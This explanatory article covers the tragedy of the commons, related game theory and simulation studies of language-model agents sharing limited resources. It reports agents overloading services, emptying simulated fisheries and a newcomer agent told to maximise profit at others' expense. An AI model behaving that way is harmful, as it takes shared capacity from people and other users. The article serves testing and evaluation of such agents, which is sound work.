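# Collective outcomes when AI agents and people share limited resources

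## How sensible individual choices can ruin a shared resource

People share many resources that none of them controls alone, such as roads, fishing grounds, irrigation water and the capacity of a website. Each user may take what seems sensible to them, but together they may wear the resource out, crowd it or leave part of it unused. Economists have studied such outcomes since the 1950s, and biologists and political scientists joined them later. The subject now also includes software that acts for individual users and is built on large language models (programs trained on text, which can produce plans and commands as well as prose). Many such programs may draw on one resource at once, alongside people who use it directly.

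*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that limits how many requests it will handle. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on how much each should use. They act too fast and too often for users to approve each step, so a user gives a general instruction and the assistant carries it out.

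The trouble can start with one sensible choice. Suppose a busy clinic's booking system can answer 600 requests a minute and turns away any surplus at random. A hundred assistants each check for a free appointment five times a minute, and fifty people booking for themselves each send two requests a minute. That makes 600, so everyone gets an answer. Then one assistant, whose user badly wants an appointment, starts checking ten times a minute. Demand rises to 605, and the system turns away fewer than one request in a hundred, while this user gets nearly twice as many chances of catching a cancellation.

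But the other ninety-nine assistants can make the same choice. Once they all do, 1,100 requests arrive each minute and the service can answer only 55% of them. Each assistant gets about five and a half answers a minute, up from five, and none of their users is ahead of the others. The people at their keyboards, who changed nothing, have nearly half of their requests refused. Many real services slow requests down instead of refusing them, so everyone waits longer. Willis and colleagues note that something close to this has already happened, when programs gathering training data for language models knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

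### The basic terms

The booking system is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users out, and what one user takes leaves less for the others. A payoff is a number that measures how well one participant did. In the clinic example, let each answer add one point and each refusal subtract half a point, since a refusal wastes time. If everyone shows restraint, an assistant scores 5 and a person scores 2. After the rush, an assistant scores about 3.2 and a person about 0.6.

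A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The rush is a Nash equilibrium because if one assistant went back to five requests a minute while the rest carried on, its score would fall to about 1.6. The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the group the highest total payoff, which here is 600 points, compared with 350 in the rush. The total doesn't measure how the points are distributed. It would still be 600 if the assistants took all 600 answers and the people sent no requests.

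A language-model agent is a large language model that reads the state of a task and chooses actions towards a goal it was given. Researchers mostly study groups of these agents with multi-agent simulations, which are programs that play a situation out round by round. In each round, the program tracks the resource, shows each agent the information it is allowed to see, collects the agents' choices and calculates their payoffs. Some research teams query the model afresh every round. Willis and colleagues ask it once for a strategy in plain language, then have the same model turn that strategy into code, which makes it practical to run groups of 256 agents.

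### Three failures that need separate tests

A forest or a fish population regrows at a pace that depends on how much is left, so taking too much today leaves less to take later, and the damage builds up over time. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated an energy reserve with this property. Four copies of one model each ran a household with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night, and each could draw on the reserve. When the households' demand was 20 percent above the most that regrowth could replace, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The shortage came late. The second half of each run accounted for at least 93 percent of the energy that the households had to buy from outside, so a test that stopped after a few rounds would have shown four well-supplied households. When regrowth could cover demand, the same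 agents with the same instructions left the reserve in good condition.

Crowding is different because the capacity of a road, a server or a bar is fixed and is available again in the next round, whatever happened in the last. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to ask for one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. If too many asked, the system overloaded and everyone who had asked lost out. Three of the 154 agents in these trials asked in every round and never got anything, because every round was overloaded.

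Capacity can also sit idle while somebody needs it. If the assistants in the clinic example all respond to refusals by staying away for ten minutes, appointments go unfilled and no alarm sounds. Mori and Johnson count unused capacity as a loss in its own right. About a quarter of their agents held back too much, asking in only one round out of five on average, and three of these went 100 rounds without getting a single unit. The groups were tiny and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but a count of overloads would miss this kind of underuse.

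The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. Telling agents to take less can save a fishery, but it leaves even more capacity unused when some is already idle. On a service with fixed capacity, it helps only until demand falls to capacity.

### Choices that are rational but local

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known account of how good reasoning can lead to overuse. A herdsman on an open pasture considers adding one animal. He would keep all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing would do harm of about −1, but he would bear only a fraction of it because all the herdsmen share it. So he adds the animal, then another, and the other herdsmen do the same. His choice is rational because it is the best one for him whatever the others do. It is also local because he ignores the harm to others. The tragedy of the commons is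 the overuse that results when each user gains from taking more but all users share the harm.

An assistant told to serve its user is in the herdsman's position, but it can also drain a shared resource by serving that user badly. A tester can't tell which happened from the drained resource alone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each language-model agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned it that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later capacity for the whole group. They then computed what purely self-interested players would do if they valued each later round at 95 percent of the one before. Those players would have kept the reserve healthy because they would need it themselves. The language-model agents emptied it and then went short, so they failed to keep even their own households supplied.

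This result is limited because the selfish players in the calculation could follow only simple fixed rules, and they too drained the reserve when they valued each later round at 90 percent of the one before. The agents were never told how much to value later rounds. So the experiment supports the claim that the agents behaved like impatient players, but it doesn't show why. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows, or an inability to coordinate would each produce the same behavior. With more reasoning effort, one of the three models avoided most of the damage, but the other two did no better.

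Groups of well-meaning agents can also get poor results. Willis and colleagues asked models to write strategies under instructions such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". In their common-pool game, groups of 64 such strategies, all written by the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reached a welfare efficiency of only 50 percent, on a scale where 0 is the group's worst possible total payoff and 100 percent is its best. These agents had no selfish aim to restrain. A group has a coordination failure when it reaches a poor outcome even though a better one is available that would suit its members' own interests, and rules that punish greed may do little to fix this.

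### From fisheries to language models

The economic theory began with fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", meaning no surplus after the costs of fishing. If anyone may fish, boats keep joining until no surplus is left. A single owner would stop adding boats earlier and keep the surplus. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) report that Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, usually get the credit for first stating the conventional theory, and that Hardin does not mention them.

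Hardin credited William Forster Lloyd, who had sketched the pasture in an 1833 pamphlet. Hardin added a name, a memorable picture and a blunt conclusion: "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as a remedy, with taxes and parking meters as everyday examples. For crowded national parks, he listed private sale, auction, merit, lottery, and first come, first served, and called them all objectionable. The operator of an overloaded online service has much the same options.

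Critics have disputed both Hardin's diagnosis and his suggestion that ruin is inevitable. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's article influential but conceptually flawed, and prefers the older literature on property rights, including Gordon's paper. Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons" in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The most important reply came from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose 1990 book described communities that had managed pastures, forests and water for generations. One of them, the Swiss village of Törbel, has had written bylaws for its common land since 1483, according to the website Power Explained. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) wrote that many communities do well over long periods while others fail to prevent overuse, and that the conventional theory was wrong to predict that all would fail.

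The successful communities had neighbours who watched one another's use, penalties that rose with repeated offences, and rules at several levels. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom also reported that just letting participants in experiments communicate reduced overharvesting, although standard game theory predicts that it should not. The assistants on the shared service have none of these arrangements. They are anonymous, they cannot talk, and nobody penalises them, so Ostrom's findings give no reason to expect them to manage the resource well unless somebody sets up such arrangements for them.

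Arthur (1994) introduced a classic model of crowding in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if all expect a quiet night, all go and the bar is packed. Arthur simulated the problem by giving each person a handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and letting each act on whichever rule had lately been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, though the people who went kept changing. Attendance in single weeks still varied above and below 60, so an average at the target level can hide both crowded nights and empty tables. Zambrano (2004) later analysed the problem as a game and worked out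 its equilibria.

Arthur's result depended on variety among the forecasts, and he left open what would happen if everyone had the same set. Copies of one language model come close to that condition. Mori and Johnson attribute overload to agents that reason alike from the same history and therefore make correlated choices. Their data support this only weakly, because in groups that shared one personality prompt, the agents' choices were only slightly correlated from round to round. The optimistic groups, which did worst, overloaded the system mainly because each agent asked for the resource nearly all the time.

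The idea that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the tragedy of the commons is older than language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace it to Turner, who proposed it in 1993 and argued that researchers should study the problem in test environments. Later researchers trained programs to harvest simulated commons using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. In 2024, GovSim put language-model agents in charge of a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it.

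### The order of work for a tester

To judge whether a new assistant would do harm on the clinic's booking system, a tester first computes the refusal rates that best use, self-interested use and random choice would each give. Without these baselines, a refusal rate of 45 percent is hard to interpret. The tester then simulates agents using the system as it is, for long enough that slow damage can show. If the agents do badly, the tester varies the rules (a quota, a fee, a chance to communicate) to see which changes the outcome.

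The tests so far have all been simulations. If they included simulated people, the tester has to compare those people's choices with the choices of real people in the same situation. The next step is to run trials in which people and agents use the resource together, because people may respond to an assistant's rush for appointments by giving up, complaining or getting assistants of their own. The tester can then score the assistant by how its presence affects the payoffs of its own user and everyone else. A good score holds only for the conditions of the test, so the last step is to monitor the deployed system to see how many requests arrive, how many the service refuses, and whether people who book for themselves still get appointments.

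## Working out the best, the selfish and the random outcome

A tester can compute the social optimum, the Nash equilibrium and the random-choice reference from the rules of a situation before running any agents. The random-choice reference is the expected outcome if each participant chose independently by flipping a suitably weighted coin, so it shows how much a group can get without any thought. A shared well, a fishery and a pair of roads show how the calculations work and where they can mislead.

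### A well used for one season

Suppose N farmers pump water from the same well for one season. Each chooses how many hours to pump, x, and X is their total. Pumping lowers the water table, so an hour of pumping earns a − bX after fuel costs, where a is what an hour would earn at an untouched well and b is how much each extra hour reduces everyone's hourly earnings. A farmer who pumps for x hours earns x(a − bX).

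The group earns X(a − bX). This is zero if nobody pumps, and zero again at X = a/b, when the fuel costs as much as the water is worth. The curve between those points is a symmetrical hump, so earnings peak halfway, at X = a/(2b), where the group earns a²/(4b).

A selfish farmer takes everyone else's hours as given. One more hour earns a − bX but lowers the return on each of the farmer's own x hours by b, so the farmer adds hours until a − bX = bx. The extra hour also lowers what the other farmers earn, but the farmer ignores that loss, as Hardin's herdsman did. The farmers are all alike, so each pumps X/N hours, and substituting this for x gives X = Na/((N + 1)b). The group then earns a fraction 4N/(N + 1)² of the best possible total.

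With a = 120, b = 1 and four farmers, the group earns the most, 3,600, when it pumps for 60 hours in total. Each farmer then pumps for 15 hours and earns 900. At the Nash equilibrium, each pumps for 24 hours, which is 60% longer, and earns 576, which is 36% less. The group pumps for 96 hours and earns 2,304, or 64% of the most it could. A toll of 45 per hour would bring the equilibrium back to 60 hours. With ten farmers and no toll, the group earns 33% of the most it could at equilibrium. With a hundred it earns 4%, which is close to Gordon's fishery, where no surplus is left.

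### When the same farmers return every year

Suppose the four farmers share the well every season. They agree to pump for 15 hours each, and if anyone breaks the agreement, all of them go back to 24 hours for good. If one farmer cheats while the others pump for a total of 45 hours, the cheater does best by pumping for 37.5 hours, which earns about 1,406. The cheater gains 506 in the first season but loses 324 in every later season, by earning 576 instead of 900.

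Whether cheating is profitable depends on δ, the weight that the farmer puts on next season's earnings relative to this season's. The later losses are worth 324 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals the gain of 506 when δ is about 0.61. Above that value, the threat is enough to keep everyone at 15 hours. For N farmers the threshold is 1/(1 + E), where E is the one-season efficiency 4N/(N + 1)². It rises to 0.75 with ten farmers and 0.96 with a hundred.

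The weight can stand for impatience or for the chance of another season. As a chance, 0.61 isn't demanding, since a game with a 61% chance of continuing after each season lasts only about two and a half seasons on average. It is harder to make sure that all the farmers have the same agreement in mind, notice a breach and carry out the threat. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* cites about two decades of theory in which credible punishment sustains cooperation, but only under certain conditions.

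Pumping 24 hours every season also remains a Nash equilibrium, however patient the farmers are. So the selfish reference for a patient group covers at least the range from 2,304 to 3,600 a season. A tester who gives only the lower figure may mistake self-interested cooperation for altruism.

### Turning totals into a score

The 64% above is a ratio to the best total. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) explains two such ratios used in computer science. The "price of anarchy" compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the optimum, and the "price of stability" compares the best Nash equilibrium with the optimum. The two can differ greatly. In one example, k users split the cost of a network link, and everyone may settle on a link that costs about k times as much as a cheaper one because nobody gains by switching alone.

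Welfare efficiency measures from the group's worst possible total instead of from zero:

welfare efficiency = (actual total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

The worst total depends on what the rules allow. If each of the four farmers may pump for at most 30 hours, they can pump at most 120 hours between them, so the worst total is zero and selfish play scores 64%. If the limit is 60 hours each, they could pump 240 hours, so the worst total is a loss of 28,800 and the same selfish play scores 96%.

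The random-choice reference also depends on the limit on each farmer's hours. If each farmer picks any number of hours from 0 to 30 with equal chance, the group pumps 60 hours on average and can expect to earn 3,300. That is a score of 92%, far ahead of selfish play. If the limit is raised to 60 hours each, the group can expect to lose 1,200 and score 85%, well behind selfish play at 96%. So a score means little unless the tester also publishes the raw totals and the limits on each choice.

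### A fishery that regrows

In a common model of a fishery, a stock S grows by rS(1 − S/K) each round, where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is zero at S = 0 and S = K, and peaks at rK/4 when S = K/2. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per round that regrowth can replace indefinitely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same growth rule for their energy reserve.

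With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 10 units a round, at a stock of 50. Suppose five users start from there, and in each round the stock grows before they harvest. If each takes 2 units, the stock grows from 50 to 60, falls back to 50 and can go on doing so forever. If each takes 3, they want 15 units a round, and the stock shrinks slowly at first and then fast (figures rounded):

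| Round | Stock at start | Growth | Wanted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 15 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 9.9 | 15 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 9.6 | 15 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 34.5 | 9.0 | 15 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 8.2 | 15 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 21.7 | 6.8 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 15 | 0 |

In the eighth round only 4.4 units are available, and the fishery is finished. By then the greedy group has caught 109 units, compared with 80 for a group that takes 2 units each per round. The restrained group doesn't overtake the greedy one until the eleventh round, so a ten-round test that ranked groups by total catch would put the greedy group first.

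The result also depends on whether the users harvest before or after the stock grows. If they harvest first, taking 2 each from a stock of 50 leaves 40, which grows back to only 49.6. The shortfall widens every round, and by the 23rd the stock is too small for everyone to take 2. Harvesting the exact maximum leaves no margin for such an error. A total of 9 units a round is much safer, because the stock then recovers to about 66 from any starting point above 34.

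The random outcome has no short formula, because the amount taken in each round affects how much the stock regrows in the next. If each user tosses a coin to take 1 or 3 units, the group takes 10 on average, but regrowth averages less than 10 because the stock keeps drifting away from 50. The stock eventually runs out, and the tester has to simulate many runs to find out how soon.

### Why selfish users may leave fish in the sea

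The selfish outcome is harder to work out for a stock than for a single season, because each user's catch changes how much is left for everyone later. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, solved a case with two users whose catches depend on the current stock and not on anyone's past behaviour. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the derivation step by step.

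In this model, a stock y left after the harvest grows to y^α by the next round, where α is between 0 and 1. Stocks are scaled so that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each of the two users values a catch at its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each also puts weight δ on the next round. The best result comes from the users together taking a share 1 − δα of the stock each round. Selfish users each take (1 − δα)/(2 − δα).

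With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the best plan is to take 55% of the stock each round, and the stock settles at 0.45. Two selfish users together take 71%, and the stock settles at 0.29. Their catch ends up 17% smaller than under the best plan, but they can keep fishing indefinitely. Repeating the derivation for five selfish users gives a stock of 0.14.

Each user holds back because it will be fishing next round too. But it doesn't hold back enough, because it gets only part of the benefit. The fish it leaves increase the next round's catch for both users.

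A nearly empty stock multiplies very fast in this model, which protects it, but survival isn't guaranteed under other growth rules. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage. With δ = 0.9 and growth between about 11% and 22%, a well-managed stock grows without limit, while two selfish users run it down to nothing.

Selfish users can even take too little. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) studies the same family of games and gives an example in which the users underexploit the resource. It also proves that the users' payoffs always fall short of the best possible. So a large stock at the end of a run doesn't show that the agents used the resource well.

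More users make ruin more likely. In *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, Sorger (1998) found that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many equilibria. In some, the stock stays close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time, but harvesting at full capacity is also an equilibrium if there are enough players. In a model by Dasgupta, a fall in the cost of harvesting can also ruin an unmanaged common. This is a worry for online services because an AI assistant makes each extra request almost free for its user.

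Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, distinguish a resource with a fixed set of users from one that anybody may use. Hardin's argument applies to the open resource. They show that with a fixed set of users, almost any path of the stock, sustainable or not, can be the equilibrium of some game. The result is weaker than it sounds because they may choose a different game for each path. One of their examples requires users to value the next period at about 1% of the present one.

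Threats can work in a fishery as they did at the well. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the users of Levhari and Mirman's fishery react to each other's past catches and gave conditions under which they reach the best outcome. With α = 0.5, two users can reach it if δ is at least about 0.55. Amir and Nannerup's paper has two slips that affect anyone copying its formulas. The condition for a successful threat contains log(1 − αδ) where the derivation gives log(1 + αδ), and the section on percentage growth swaps the equations for good management and selfish use.

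Most test environments are too complicated to solve with algebra. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues searched for the selfish outcome numerically, using simple rules under which each household contributes, saves and draws fixed fractions. They began with a few candidate rules and worked out an equilibrium among them. Then they looked for rules that would do better against that equilibrium, added any they found and solved the game again. They stopped when no switch they could find raised a household's payoff by more than about 5%. The result is an approximate equilibrium, and a rule that reacts to the state of the reserve might still do better against it.

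### Two roads

Every morning, N drivers each choose between two identical roads. When n drivers take the same road, the trip takes each of them 20 + 80n/N minutes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used this game to compare language-model agents with people.

If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average travel time is

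p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

An even split therefore gives the shortest average trip, 60 minutes, and any uneven split raises the average, whichever road is more crowded. A group that alternates daily between 47:3 and 3:47 uses both roads equally over the week, but its drivers average 91 minutes every day.

To find the selfish outcome, the tester checks whether any driver would gain by switching roads alone. At a split of 47 to 3, close to what some of the agent groups in the study settled into, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes but would need only 26.4 as the fourth driver on the other road. This split is therefore not an equilibrium. Even at 26 to 24, a driver who left the busier road would save 1.6 minutes. With 50 drivers, the only fixed assignment in which nobody would gain by switching is 25 on each road, which is also the best outcome.

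So selfishness can't explain a lopsided split in this game. A 47:3 split is a coordination failure because the agents are failing their own users.

This would change if the roads were of different kinds. Roughgarden and Tardos discuss an old example by the economist Arthur Pigou, restated here in minutes. One road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and need 60 minutes. An even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes.

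For larger networks, a tester can find a selfish outcome by letting one driver at a time switch to a faster route until no driver can save time by switching. Mansour, Pochter and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Learning Theory*, give a short proof that this process always ends. Each switch lowers a single number, calculated for the whole network, by exactly the time the driver saves, and that number can't fall forever. From a 47:3 split, the process takes 22 moves. It works only if the drivers move in turn, since a crowd that switches all at once just blocks the other road. The proof also assumes that all drivers add the same load. If some add more than others, there may be no stable assignment.

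For the random-choice reference, each driver tosses a fair coin. The share p then varies around one half with a variance of 1/(4N), so the expected average is 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 60.8 minutes with 50 drivers and 62 with 20. Over 55 mornings, a group of 50 coin-tossers would usually average within 0.3 minutes of 60.8. If 50 agents average 61 minutes, they have done about as well as random choice, and the tester has no evidence that they coordinated.

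Coin-tossing is also a Nash equilibrium of this game, because if everyone else tosses a coin, both roads look equally good. Roughgarden and Tardos show the same for jobs that pick machines at random. Such an equilibrium is almost as good as the best outcome on two large roads, but much worse when there are as many options as users. If ten jobs choose at random among ten machines, each job will share its machine with an average of 0.9 others, for a total of 1.9 jobs, whereas the best assignment gives each job its own machine.

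The coin needs a different weight when capacity isn't half of demand. In Arthur's bar, which is pleasant with fewer than 60 of 100 people, a coin that sends each person out with probability 0.6 produces an average attendance of 60, but the bar is still too full on slightly more than half of the nights. Coordinating by coin is harder still in Mori and Johnson's small groups. If three agents compete for one unit, taking turns would serve one of them every round. If each instead asks with probability one third, exactly one asks in 44% of rounds, nobody asks in 30%, and the system overloads in the other 26%.

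### Settings that change the answer

Even the best outcome depends on when the game ends. Over eight rounds, the five users of the fishery could together take 10 units a round and then all 60 remaining units in the last round, for a total of 130. That beats both the 80 units of steady restraint and the greedy group's 109, but it leaves no fish, so a tester who wants the stock to survive has to give the final stock a value. A known last round also destroys the farmers' agreement at the well. In the last season, no farmer can threaten to retaliate later, so all pump 24 hours. Since they will do so whatever happens in the season before, they have no reason to hold back in that season either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

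Discounting can make depletion optimal. Suppose all fish caught in the same round are worth the same per unit, but a unit caught next round is worth 0.95 of a unit caught now. Leaving another unit in the water is then worthwhile only if it adds more than about 0.05 units of growth by the next round. The best stock to leave falls from 50 to about 43. If the weight on next round's catch is 0.9 instead of 0.95, the best stock is 36. Below about 0.71, even a sole owner would catch everything at once, because this stock never grows by more than 40% a round. If the tester picks a weight that low, agents that wipe out the fishery will match the social optimum.

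What users can observe has a less obvious effect. Amir and Nannerup found that two selfish users reach the best outcome if both must fix all their catches in advance. Neither can then respond to the other's restraint by catching more, so a user who spares fish keeps the benefit. Users who see only the current stock overfish the most. If they can also see past catches, they can make threats, and the outcome may lie anywhere between that level of overfishing and the optimum, depending on the parameters. These results hold only where nothing random affects the stock and one user's catch doesn't lower the price the other gets.

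At the well, a farmer who keeps to 15 hours and earns 562 instead of 900 knows that somebody cheated, but not who, and a dry year would look much the same. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed their agents the state of the reserve but not what the others had drawn, so a reference outcome that relies on punishing a particular cheat would be the wrong one for those agents.

Finally, the tester has to decide whose payoffs count. Roughgarden and Tardos distinguish the sum of all costs from the cost to the worst-off participant. With 50 drivers, coin-tossing adds only 0.8 minutes to the average travel time but about 4.5 minutes for those on the busier road. Ezaki and colleagues report travel times separately for people and agents, because a combined average could hide long travel times for one group.

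The outcome also depends on whose payoffs each agent counts. Suppose one company runs the pumps of two of the four farmers and maximises their joint earnings. The two independent farmers pump 30 hours each, and the company pumps 30 hours in total for its two customers. The group earns 2,700 instead of 2,304. Each independent farmer's earnings rise from 576 to 900, while those of each company customer fall from 576 to 450. An assistant that takes its other users into account can thus help the group but leave its own users worse off.

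## Simulating agents that harvest a resource that regrows

A formula can give the best harvest and the selfish one, but it can't predict what a particular AI agent will take. To find out, a tester runs agents in a simulated fishery, pasture or reserve and compares the outcome with the two calculated harvests. The outcome depends partly on how the tester represents the agents.

### Ways to represent an agent

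In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and reward over many practice runs. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The agents moved around a grid and collected apples, which grew back faster where more apples remained nearby. An agent could also fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for a while. As the agents became better at collecting, they stripped the grid of apples. Later they learned to use the beam, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were collecting at any one time, although none had learned restraint.

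Learned agents show where a set of incentives leads after long practice, but not how an assistant will carry out a written instruction in a situation it has never practised.

Most recent studies prompt a language model for a move in every round. The tester can then see how the model responds to a shortage, a message from another agent or a change of wording. But every move requires a query, so groups are small, often four or five agents. A model's stated reason for a move may also not be what produced it.

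A model can instead write its whole strategy once in code, as in the tests by Willis and colleagues. The tester can read the code and run it thousands of times with little computation. This method tests the model's plan, but the finished program can't talk or respond to anything its code doesn't cover.

Hand-written rules are a useful baseline. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated agents with fixed preferences to help interpret what their language-model agents did in the same game.

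The choice of method can change the result even if the resource stays the same. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models farmers along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia. Each farmer decides every year how many fields to irrigate, and heavy use leaves less water for farmers downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. In one version, the farmers followed fixed rules, such as adding a field after a year in which the harvest was too small to live on. In another, a language model played the farmer and chose the number of fields. Two further versions used a language model to turn the situation into small games, and in one of these an expert corrected the games and a standard program solved them. The river and the fish followed the same equations in every version, but group behaviour differed greatly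 between the fixed rules, the language model and the game-based versions, so a tester who uses only one method can't tell how much of the result comes from that method.

### GovSim's lake, pasture and river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A run lasts 12 months. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and then the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the stock has collapsed and does not recover.

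Two other tasks use the same arithmetic. In the pasture task, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution task, factory owners decide how many pallets of goods to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a shared river.

If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes just 11 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month, and the group has caught 195 tons instead of the 600 it could have caught over the year.

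Selfish agents will not necessarily empty the lake. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each month. The fifth can take the other 60 tons at once, or take 10 tons a month until the game ends. If the game has no known end, taking everything is better only if the agent values next month's catch at less than about 83% of this month's. But if the other four try to empty the lake, the fifth cannot preserve the fish by holding back, so emptying the lake is also a Nash equilibrium. A collapse in GovSim may therefore be a coordination failure among agents that would all have gained from restraint.

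GovSim's main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the stock lasts all 12 months. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tons. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons, for an efficiency of 16.7%, and many of the weaker models got this score.

The printed formula for overuse can mislead anyone who copies it, because it counts a catch as overuse only if one agent takes more than the whole group's limit. Five agents who took 20 tons each would empty the lake and score zero. Groups of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake this way in a replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, but their reported overuse was 100%, so the program evidently compares each catch with one agent's share.

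Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each task. Of the 13 models in their main results, eight never kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%, GPT-4-turbo with 40%, Qwen-110B with 20% and GPT-4 with 7%. The models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, perhaps because the lake involves tracking only one quantity.

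A single newcomer could also make the successful groups more likely to fail. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the newcomer began with a large catch and cut back after the others objected.

### Talking, and being told the limit

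To measure how much communication helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the agents' monthly discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10%, and overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents had agreed on harvest limits that the resource could sustain.

Talking could not help the weakest models, because the agents fish before their first conversation and these models empty the lake in the first month. For them, the year-long simulation tests only their first decision about how much to fish.

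The researchers also tried a prompt based on "universalization", the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It raised average survival by four months and efficiency by 24%. They suggest that many models fail because they can't predict the long-term effect of greedy choices on the group, and that the prompt makes this effect explicit.

But the prompt also gave each agent the sustainable limit, by stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that amount. The gain might therefore come entirely from this number rather than from moral reasoning.

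The replication by Curvo and colleagues supports this reading. With the added prompt, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake at once to a perfect score, with every agent taking its 10 tons every month. GPT-4o had not emptied the lake without the prompt, but it had fished too little, with an efficiency of 59%. The prompt raised that to 97%. Being given the correct number would explain why over-cautious agents caught more, while an appeal against greed would not. A tester could check this by giving some groups only the number and others only the moral question.

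The models also had trouble finding the sustainable limit when no group was involved. When Piatti and colleagues asked single models how much to harvest, even the best stayed within the limit only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer, but that doesn't prove the skill was the cause, since stronger models tend to be better at most things.

### Newer models and reworded tasks

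The 2024 scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Curvo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in every run, with an efficiency of 99.5%, and GPT-4-turbo reached 100%. The lake task can no longer distinguish between models that score this high. Another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the finding that larger models do better, and tested newer models. Researchers were still building on GovSim in September 2026, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

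The most useful result of the replication is that more models succeeded when the problem was worded differently. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematical structure but replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must spend effort removing it. Of 11 models that faced both tasks, three kept the lake alive in every run, while eight kept the house livable in every run.

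The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, as flatmates do with chores, but agents at the lake never did. A simpler possible explanation is that a model may tend to name large numbers, which would ruin a lake, where the number is the size of the catch, but clean a house, where it is the amount of rubbish removed. Either way, a good score on one version doesn't show that a model is generally cooperative.

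Even a translation can matter. With instructions in Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 still kept the lake alive, but its efficiency fell from 99.5% to 71.5%.

### An energy reserve with one thing changed

GovSim shows that groups fail but doesn't show how scarce the resource must be before they do, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their energy reserve to find out. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, always in groups of four copies of one model that could not communicate.

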